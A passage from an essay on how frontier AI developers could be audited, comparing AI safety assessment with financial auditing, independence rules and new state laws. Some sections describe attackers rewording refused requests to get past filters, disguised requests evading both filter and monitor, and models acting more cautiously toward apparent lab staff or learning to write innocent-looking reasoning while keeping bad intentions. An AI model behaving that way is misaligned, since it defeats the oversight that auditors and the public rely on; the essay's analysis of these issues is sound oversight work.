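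One of the sample conclusions for AAL-3 contains a limit of this kind, with the auditors confirming that there were "no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". A limit on computing power is convenient because auditors can measure it. But a little extra training can undo a model's safety training, so a run far below the threshold could still be material.

### What thousands of clean trials show

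Auditors might hope to avoid these judgements by testing the safeguards often enough. Suppose M's developer rebuilds its filter, and the new filter blocks all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test.

If each request has a chance *p* of getting through, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

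(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The same rule explains why an auditor needs a sample of 59 invoices to rule out a 5% error rate, as 3/59 is about 5%.

For M's filter, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. That still allows up to 10,000 failures in 10 million dangerous requests. The true number could be far lower, but the test cannot show this. Even if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, which would mean 1,000 failures in 10 million requests, the filter would pass a test of 3,000 requests without a failure about 74% of the time.

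To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. An expert who spent five minutes checking each answer would need 250,000 hours to check 3 million, or roughly 140 years of full-time work. Software could grade the answers much faster, but it makes mistakes too. If it missed half of the real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would double.

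Layers of protection seem to reduce the number of trials an audit needs. Suppose a monitor reviews whatever gets past the filter. If the filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests and the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those, together they miss fewer than one in a million. Showing this would seem to take only 6,000 trials, 3,000 for each layer.

The auditor has to test the monitor on requests that got past the filter, but none did in 3,000 trials. Ordinary dangerous requests are not an adequate substitute, because a request disguised well enough to get past the filter may get past the monitor for the same reason. Multiplying the two failure rates would then understate the risk, as it does in the audit risk model when one dishonest manager gets around the controls and also deceives the auditor.

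A person whose request gets through must still understand the answer, get the materials and avoid arrest before they can cause a catastrophe. These obstacles probably reduce the risk a great deal, but an auditor cannot test them by running 3,000 trials.

### Attackers who learn

The formula also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones and that each has the same, independent chance of success. Testers can break the independence assumption by accident. If the 3,000 requests are 30 ideas, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and the upper bound would then be about 10%.

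Attackers deliberately look for requests that get past a safety filter. When a request is refused, they can use the refusal as a clue, change the wording and try again. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it or post it online. The filter's failure rate could then jump from almost zero to almost 100% for people who copy that wording, even though the filter hasn't changed. An average failure rate over thousands of random requests therefore gives very little information about the best request a clever attacker could find.

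For deliberate misuse, an audit is more informative if it measures how much effort an attacker needs. Brundage and colleagues want adaptive testing of the kind used in computer security, where companies hire specialists to break into their systems by combining small weaknesses. An auditor might report that five specialists, with a stated level of access, failed to defeat M's filter in 400 hours. A sixth specialist might still succeed, as might the same five with more time, but the result gives readers a rough idea of how difficult the attack is, which 3,000 stock questions would not.

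The model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Newer models no longer revealed in their visible reasoning that they had recognised the person. An auditor who appears to work for the developer may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

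Results from one version of a model may not hold for another. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied training snapshots of an OpenAI o3 model that had received no safety training. Apollo trained the snapshots further and put them in situations where pleasing the grader conflicted with what the developer wanted. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier snapshot sided with the grader 40% of the time and a later one 87%, according to MINT Research.

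Statistical sampling works better for accidents. If M sometimes deletes users' files by mistake, a random sample of real sessions can give a useful estimate of the rate, because the users are not trying to cause the deletions. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, cautioned Krywko that sampling past interactions does not help anyone anticipate new problems.

### Auditing the process

Since trials cannot show that a catastrophe is unlikely enough, an auditor could give assurance only about the developer's process and controls, as in a compliance review. The sample conclusion for AAL-2 partly does this. In it, the auditors confirm that the company followed its "release gate", the checks that a model must pass before release.

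Auditors know how to check paperwork. Missing signatures are common enough for them to count, and a 5% failure rate may be tolerable in paperwork even when it would be disastrous in the safeguards.

However, a company can follow a good process and still produce a dangerous model. In an example from Apollo, a developer sees signs of bad intentions in a model's written reasoning and responds by training it on better examples. Each correction may be sensible and fully documented, but after enough of them the model may only have learned to write innocent-looking reasoning. An auditor who approved every step would have approved this model.

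An auditor can also confirm that a control exists without knowing how well it works. MINT Research notes that Anthropic screened the training environments for its Claude Mythos Preview model, but said it had "not quantified the effectiveness" of the screening and had found some problematic environments only after training on them. An auditor could accurately report that the screening took place, but readers would still have little idea how much it had caught.

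### Trying to defeat a safety case

Alternatively, the developer could write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and the auditor could try to refute it. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

The main claim for M might be that its release does not significantly raise the chance of a biological attack. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, would support it: M gives a novice little useful help, the filter stops most of that help, the developer closes the accounts of people who keep trying, and nobody can steal the weights.

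The auditor would look for false evidence, irrelevant evidence, and gaps such as a cloud service that offers M without the filter. The developer would have to respond to each objection by supplying better evidence, weakening the claim or changing the safeguards.

This comes much closer to the question of whether M is safe and shows readers which assumptions the conclusion depends on. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to verify most or all of a company's safety case at AAL-2, and every material part of it at AAL-3.

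A safety case can survive an audit and still be wrong, because the auditors may not have been clever enough, may have had too little time, or may have shared the developer's blind spots. The developer also chooses how to frame the argument, and a long, well-written case can make reviewers too deferential. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about leaving too much certification to the manufacturer. However hard the auditors try, they can report only that they found no decisive flaw. This conclusion has the same form as an accountant's limited assurance, even when far more work supports it.

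The two approaches would work better together. M's safety case would list the controls it depends on, such as the filter screening every exchange, and a process audit could check each of them, including any exceptions for contractors. The auditor might then report that the controls were working, that four specialists had failed to refute the case in three months, and that the conclusion depends heavily on an untested belief about what a novice could do with M's help. The auditor should decline to give an opinion on the probability of a catastrophe.

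## Independence: who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

Even a carefully worded audit report is of little use if the auditor is afraid to reach an unfavourable conclusion. In most AI assessments so far, the developer has chosen the assessor, negotiated the terms and controlled access to the model, and could decline to work with that assessor again.

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if only the evidence affects their judgement. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about all their ties to the company would still trust them. Because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, most of the rules deal with appearance. An auditor whose sister is the client's finance director has to turn down the job, even if the auditor is honest.

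An auditor paid a large fee has more to lose by upsetting the client, and side business such as consulting adds to the amount at stake. An auditor who helped design a control may be slow to find fault with it. Auditors and client staff who have worked together for years also tend to trust each other and check less. AI evaluators face a further problem, because a developer can usually just stop giving them access to its models, whereas the law requires a listed company to have an audit.

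### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had audited the energy company Enron since the 1980s. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting and tax advice. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work. Many of Andersen's staff had desks at Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen.

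Andersen asked Enron to correct $51 million of errors in its 1997 accounts, but Enron refused. Andersen approved the accounts anyway and treated the errors as immaterial, although Enron's reported profit that year was only $105 million. Andersen argued that 1997 had been an unusually poor year and that a normal year's profit was a fairer comparison.

In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep a client as risky as Enron. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and kept it. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters. Bass, an in-house accounting expert, had objected to some of Enron's deals.

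Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded many Enron documents that autumn, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

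An audit firm can be financially independent of a client while the people who make the decisions are not. Enron was the biggest client of Andersen's Houston office, and the career of the partner in charge depended on it. But Enron supplied only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a rule against a firm depending too heavily on one client would not have caught the problem. Nobody can prove that Enron's fees changed any particular decision.

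### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also created the PCAOB. The Act bans a listed company's auditor from selling it bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing, financial computer systems and several other services. The auditor can still sell it tax advice if the board's audit committee approves beforehand. The partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over their roles after five years. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or chief financial officer, the audit firm must wait a year before auditing that company again.

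The Act took the choice of auditor away from managers. A committee of directors now appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, and those directors may not take consulting fees from the company.

But the company still pays the auditor. Directors can also have their own reasons to prefer an easy audit, such as protecting the share price or their reputations. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms, so a firm can keep a client for decades as long as it rotates the partners who lead the audit.

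A company can still dismiss its auditor, but SEC rules require it to announce the change within four business days and disclose any significant recent disagreement over the accounts. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's statements.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Enron case cannot show whether auditors would do better if somebody other than the company they audit chose and paid them. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how about half of a group of plants were audited.

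Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

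The study covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that the researchers found to be subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

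The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers arranged back-checks at some of these plants too. Auditors had reported that only 7% of them exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

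| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had, so the improvement did not come only from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

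Pollution also fell, averaging 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system about six months after the last audits. The fall was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator punished large violations much more harshly than small ones. It threatened closure or ordered a power cut in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group make the effect look larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

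They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also could not tell how much each part of the new system contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The parts probably also depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. If back-checks had been the only change, plants would still have chosen their own auditors, who would have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

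### A market with six clients

The finding most relevant to AI is that the same audit firms reported differently when their clients no longer chose or paid them. Model M's developer benefits from a score under 70%, much as a factory owner benefits from a reading under the legal limit. The weak response from the mildly polluting plants is also relevant, because a developer may ignore an honest audit if nobody acts on the findings.

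Other features of the experiment would be hard to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, whereas there are only five or six leading frontier AI developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the specialised organisations testing frontier AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff in total.

With so few clients, auditors would still be tempted to please developers even if they were assigned at random. An auditor that offends one developer may be assigned the same developer again two years later, and the others will have read its report. Elsewhere, rules often treat an audit firm as too dependent on a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Even a firm that audited all six frontier developers for equal fees would exceed both limits if it had no other clients, because each developer would supply nearly 17% of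 its fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold for AI may have to be higher, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of client.

Back-checks also need a right answer to check against. A second team could repeat M's biology test or review the test logs again, but if the two teams disagreed about the 70% cutoff, nobody could say which one deserved the accuracy bonus. Back-checking 20% of six annual audits would also produce only about one comparison a year.

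A Gujarat auditor spent about a day at a plant on each visit, but auditing a whole AI company takes months, and the auditor has far more to learn. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year in complicated cases like this.

A small market might help by giving each auditor a more valuable reputation to protect, but this did not stop Andersen, one of only five giant firms, from approving Enron's accounts.

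### Evaluators and the companies they test

Some AI evaluators have written policies on conflicts of interest, and they disagree about fees. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay a fair market price for its work, because it wants evaluation to become a normal industry. It refuses payments that depend on the result, and separate grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Apollo staff with a financial interest in a developer do not work on that developer's evaluation.

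Both policies are reasonable, but each leaves a gap. An evaluator funded by fees needs repeat customers, and Apollo's published rules don't cap how much of its income can come from one developer. METR depends instead on donors, who may have their own ties to developers. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-founded one of these donors, Schmidt Sciences, and METR assesses Google's models. There is no sign that this tie has affected METR's findings, but the appearance test is meant to cover ties of this kind.

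This problem may grow. According to the technology news site TNW, one estimate puts the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. If much of the money for independent scrutiny comes from AI fortunes, a fall in AI companies' value could shrink the budgets of the people checking them.

METR also gets "significant free tokens", meaning free use of developers' models, and AVERI accepts similar credits. Some of this is access needed for the assessment, and financial auditors don't pay clients for access either. But METR uses the tokens for its general research and engineering too, which makes them a benefit that a developer could take away. Evaluators could avoid this by paying for ordinary use and accepting free use only for assessments.

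Access probably puts more pressure on evaluators than credits do. METR is unusually frank about how much it relies on good relationships with developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, and it had a "relatively high bar" for objecting to one. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

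METR stands by its conclusions, and it got better terms than before. Under earlier agreements, it had to submit certain reports for the company's approval. This time the companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. OpenAI has also disclosed some of the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers.

Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, but a reader cannot tell whether a claim was cut for that reason or to spare the company. More seriously, any company could have left the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after seeing a worrying draft, the published report would still have covered four companies, and readers would not have known about the fifth. By contrast, a listed company that drops its financial auditor has to announce it.

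People also move between developers and evaluators, as Brundage did. Former employees know where to look, but they may own shares in their old employer or be reluctant to criticise their friends. An evaluator who hopes to work at a developer one day may also not want to antagonise people there.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI developers in either direction. Where that would leave too few experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under supervision. Shares in private companies can be hard to sell quickly, so Anthropic's stock market listing in November should eventually make it easier for its former staff to sell theirs and become eligible. The listing may also put Anthropic shares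 into index funds that many auditors own, and the rules would have to specify whether owning such a fund counts as owning the shares.

An auditor's independence is also at risk if it previously advised the developer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. She points out that the White House accord does not specify what independence requires, whereas Illinois's AI law contains independence rules. Desai's own company sells AI assessments and could benefit from stricter requirements, but her example is fair. METR has a mild version of the same problem. It prototyped a way of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have built their safety frameworks on the idea. METR can still judge whether a company follows its framework, but someone else should judge whether the underlying idea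 is sound.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

Even with good conflict-of-interest policies, the developer still picks the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Brundage and colleagues want progress on alternatives to this arrangement by the end of 2026, but they do not recommend a particular one because there is so little evidence.

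Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around for the most lenient auditor. A developer could reasonably object that it might be assigned an auditor who does not understand its systems or cannot keep its secrets. The draw could therefore include only auditors who have passed tests of competence and security, and an outside body could rule on objections to particular auditors. If only three auditors qualified, the draw would not be very random, but the developer still would not choose its own auditor.

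Developers could also pay into a common pool. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes an AI Assessment Fund, for which the Frontier Model Forum would bring the companies together and provide the first money. An auditor's fee would then depend less on any one client. But because the Forum is the developers' own body, the auditors might depend on all their clients at once. A compulsory levy run by a body that the developers do not control would be better. It need not be expensive, since six AAL-2 audits a year, at roughly $1 million each, would cost about $6 million.

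Brundage and colleagues also like the idea of insurers paying for audits, since insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. This could work well for ordinary losses, but it would work less well for catastrophes, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $2 trillion.

A government could appoint the auditor and set the fee, but governments have interests too. They may buy the developer's models, want it to beat foreign competitors, or be in a dispute with it. They also already fund evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is among METR's supporters. A fixed term would reduce officials' influence over what the auditor reported, because they could not remove the auditor for an inconvenient finding.

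Compulsory rotation of audit firms is an older idea, which three former SEC chairmen supported in testimony around the time of Sarbanes-Oxley, as Duflo and colleagues note. The EU now requires it for listed companies, generally after ten years, though member states can allow longer. A new firm has no earlier judgements of its own to defend, but it knows the client least in its first year. With so few AI auditors, a developer might also soon run out of new ones. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reports, probably because an auditor who was about to lose one plant still wanted to attract the next. Changing the lead auditor while keeping the firm would be cheaper and would address familiarity with the client, but the firm would still depend on the client's fees.

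Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt. Several evaluation organisations set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and forbids payment that depends on the result. The usual objection to disclosure is that a reader who learns, for example, that METR gets free tokens cannot work out how far to discount its findings.

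Publishing the contract would be more useful than publishing a list of the auditor's ties to the developer, because it would show who set the scope of the audit and who could block the report. Few developers would want to publish a contract that let them narrow an audit halfway through or withhold a bad result. Scope can matter as much as money. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

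Developers could adopt some of this without a new law. A developer could appoint an auditor for a single three-year term, fix the fee, scope and access at the start, and agree to explain publicly if it ended the contract early. It could also pay a second team, chosen by someone else, to repeat part of the work. The developer would still choose its main auditor, but it would have to do so before anyone knew the findings, and the auditor would not have to worry about renewal.

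## Who licenses, inspects and sues the auditors

A fixed three-year appointment would protect an honest auditor from pressure, but also protect a lazy or incompetent one. Finance has three checks on bad auditors. States license accountants, a regulator inspects their audits, and people who lose money because of a bad audit can sometimes sue.

### Licensing

In the US, only a certified public accountant can sign an audit opinion. Each state has a board of accountancy that grants licences and can suspend or revoke them. Candidates need a degree with enough accounting courses and a year or two of supervised work, and they must pass a four-part national exam. A firm that audits listed companies must also register with the PCAOB.

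Registration doesn't show that a firm is competent, or even that it is active. According to caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026), 863 of the 1,444 registered firms do no audit work of the kind the PCAOB oversees. A licence shows that an accountant once knew enough to pass the exams, but it doesn't guarantee good audits, since the Andersen partners who approved Enron's accounts were licensed.

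### Inspection

The PCAOB inspects the six firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and a few at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). They read the auditor's file, concentrating on difficult areas such as revenue, and question the audit team. An audit counts as deficient, or "Part I.A", if the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion, even if the accounts were right.

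| Firm | Deficient in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB found 46% of audits deficient in 2023 and 39% in 2024 across all the firms it inspected. For audits of brokerage firms, the 2025 figure was 66%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors look for risky audits, so these rates are not representative of all audits. They are still high for a profession with exams, detailed standards and nearly a century of practice.

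The public sees only part of the inspection results. The reports do not name the companies whose audits were deficient, so shareholders cannot tell whether their own company was one of them. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released parts of two older reports because of such failures.

There is fairly good evidence that inspection improves audits. Some foreign governments used to keep PCAOB inspectors out, so researchers could compare auditors the inspectors could reach with those they couldn't. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors within reach gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. *Public Oversight and Reporting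 Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures once the PCAOB had started inspecting the company's auditor, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Both studies rely on indirect signs because researchers can rarely observe audit quality directly.

### The audit regulator in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, and that the PCAOB's budget was cut by 9% and its staff by about 5%. The SEC then replaced most of the board. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counted 28 enforcement actions over audits in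 2025 before Williams left and five in the rest of the year.

The new board has also been loosening its rules. In June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it adopted amendments easing its quality control standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). It also planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The board still has a budget of $350m for 2027, probably more than a future inspector of AI auditors would have (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

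In August 2026 the PCAOB published the best inspection results in years for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose combined deficiency rate had fallen from 20% to 8%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is sceptical, putting the odds of so large a drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000 and calculating that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. The board dated all four firms' reports the same day the year before, but dated these between 21 May and 22 July. One possible reason is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened, because the law lets firms contest a draft report and keeps their objections secret.

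There are more innocent explanations. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton improved too, and *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that PCAOB staff saw improvement across a broad range of firms. Inspectors may also have chosen easier audits, which the 1 in 14,000 calculation does not rule out. But Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a survey of audit regulators worldwide found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024.

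The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and more than doubled in two years before falling again. Changes this large probably reflect how inspectors grade as well as how auditors perform. Each year's inspectors could also grade a few old audit files without knowing the earlier verdicts. If they found fewer faults in the same files, that would mean the standard had slipped. An inspector of AI auditors could do this from the start.

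### Lawsuits

A company can sue its own auditor for breach of contract or negligence. The suit often fails when the company's managers committed the fraud, because many courts treat their wrongdoing as the company's own. New York's highest court confirmed that rule in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010).

Outsiders have a harder time suing auditors. In the 1920s the accounting firm Touche, Niven approved a balance sheet showing that a rubber importer was worth more than $1 million, when it was insolvent. The accountants supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. One lender, Ultramares, lost its money and sued. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the same New York court ruled that Ultramares could not sue for negligence, because a careless slip could then expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".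 The lender could still sue for fraud, and gross carelessness could count as evidence of it.

Some states later made it easier for people to sue if the auditor knew they would rely on the report. California, where most leading AI developers have their headquarters, is fairly strict about who can sue. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), its Supreme Court held that only the client can sue over a negligent audit, although the particular people the auditor meant the report to influence can sue over misstatements in it.

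Federal law gives investors two main ways to sue auditors. The first is the general ban on securities fraud, under which investors have to show that the auditor meant to deceive them or, in most courts, was reckless. Since 1994 they have not been able to use it to sue an auditor for helping someone else's fraud. The second applies to people who bought shares issued in a public offering, if the offering documents contained false audited accounts. Their case is much easier because they don't have to prove intent, and the auditor has to show that it investigated properly.

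The limits on auditors' liability have a decent rationale. An audit fee is tiny compared with what investors can lose, and unlimited liability might leave nobody willing to do audits. But the limits also mean that many careless auditors will never be sued, which makes inspection more important.

### Who could audit an AI developer

An AI audit team needs people who can bring out a model's hidden abilities, attack its safeguards, judge biological and cyber threats, secure a computer system, trace missing records and question staff. Perhaps ten to twenty organisations worldwide have tested frontier models with more access than a customer gets, though nobody keeps an official count. They include METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and the British government's AI Security Institute. Most concentrate on a few dangers, and probably none could audit a whole company alone. Together they employ a few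 hundred people, compared with well over a million at the Big Four accounting firms.

A licensing exam for AI auditors, like the one accountants take, would not help much yet. Accounting examiners can ask when a company should record a sale because the rules give an answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, so examiners could not mark an answer on whether a given AI model is below its biological-weapons threshold. They could still test a candidate's statistics, knowledge of conflict-of-interest rules and ability to read computer logs.

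Three kinds of organisation could lead the audits. Accounting firms know how to sample records, document their work and take responsibility for an opinion, and they already hold licences that can be revoked. But they know less about AI models, and many sell consulting to technology companies. Security assessors are used to examining computer systems, but a system can pass a standard security review and still contain a dangerous model. Specialist evaluators understand the models best but are small and depend on developers for access.

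Desai, who runs a security assessment firm, argues that both technical and assurance skills are necessary and that neither alone qualifies someone to judge everything. She points to a new joint offering from the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

An accounting or security firm should probably lead a compliance review, with evaluators checking the technical claims. The evaluators should lead if the question is whether M is dangerous. In both cases, one organisation should sign the report and take responsibility for all of it. Otherwise, when something goes wrong, the accountants can blame the evaluators, who can say the check wasn't part of their assignment.

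### California's standards and registry

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026). Both make the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for overseeing the auditors.

SB 813 creates the status of independent verification organisation (IVO) for AI auditors that the agency recognises as expert in assessing risk. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish what applicants must show and how it will suspend or remove an IVO. Reasons for removal include misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and weak cybersecurity. IVOs may charge the companies they assess a market price, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also convene standards working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

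No developer has to hire an IVO, and the state does not endorse any model that an IVO has assessed. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require it to submit its audits or require the agency to inspect them.

According to LegiPlex, one earlier draft would have let private bodies certify AI systems and given developers of certified models a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Anyone hurt by a certified model would have had to overcome that presumption in court. The final law says only that an audit is relevant to such a case but "not conclusive". This is a sensible compromise because a careful developer can still show the audit to a jury, but a developer can't gain the presumption by finding a lenient auditor.

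The January 2026 version of SB 813 would also have created a state commission for AI standards and safety (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813*, 2026). The legislature dropped the commission and left the work to the existing agency. Another draft, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, would have let an audit test a model against an "advanced safety standard" as well as the law. The final definition covers only the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a review of whether they do so would seem to qualify, but an audit of whether those frameworks are adequate might not.

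AB 1405 sets compulsory rules for auditors rather than developers. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must provide information about themselves, pay a yearly fee and give each client a signed statement that the audit followed the law. They may not punish employees who report wrongdoing. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

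The legislature weakened this bill as well. The original start date was 1 January 2027. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids them to seek or accept such a job only during the audit, and otherwise relies on a general ban on interests that would impair independence. An auditor could therefore approve M's developer and apply for a job there days later. The final law also exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules, and sends complaints about them to the state accountancy board.

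Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" at a hearing because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, according to Citizen Portal. She had a point, since people may take a registration number on an advertisement as proof of competence. The registry's later start date helps, because SB 813's criteria should be ready a year before it opens. But an auditor can register without becoming an IVO, so the criteria will not cover every registered auditor.

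### Virginia's study

Virginia's HB 797, which the governor approved on 8 April 2026, only orders a study of IVOs, although some summaries suggest it does much more. The original bill would have had the state's technology agency license IVOs, as LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) describes. Under the final Act, in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), a legislative commission on technology and science had until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for IVOs was feasible and what it would cost. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends a framework.

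As of December 2026, no state has a working licence for AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*), and Cliff Hayes, the sponsor of HB 797, has said that Virginia will regulate AI that year (Kutner 2026, *Delegate*).

### A skipped test

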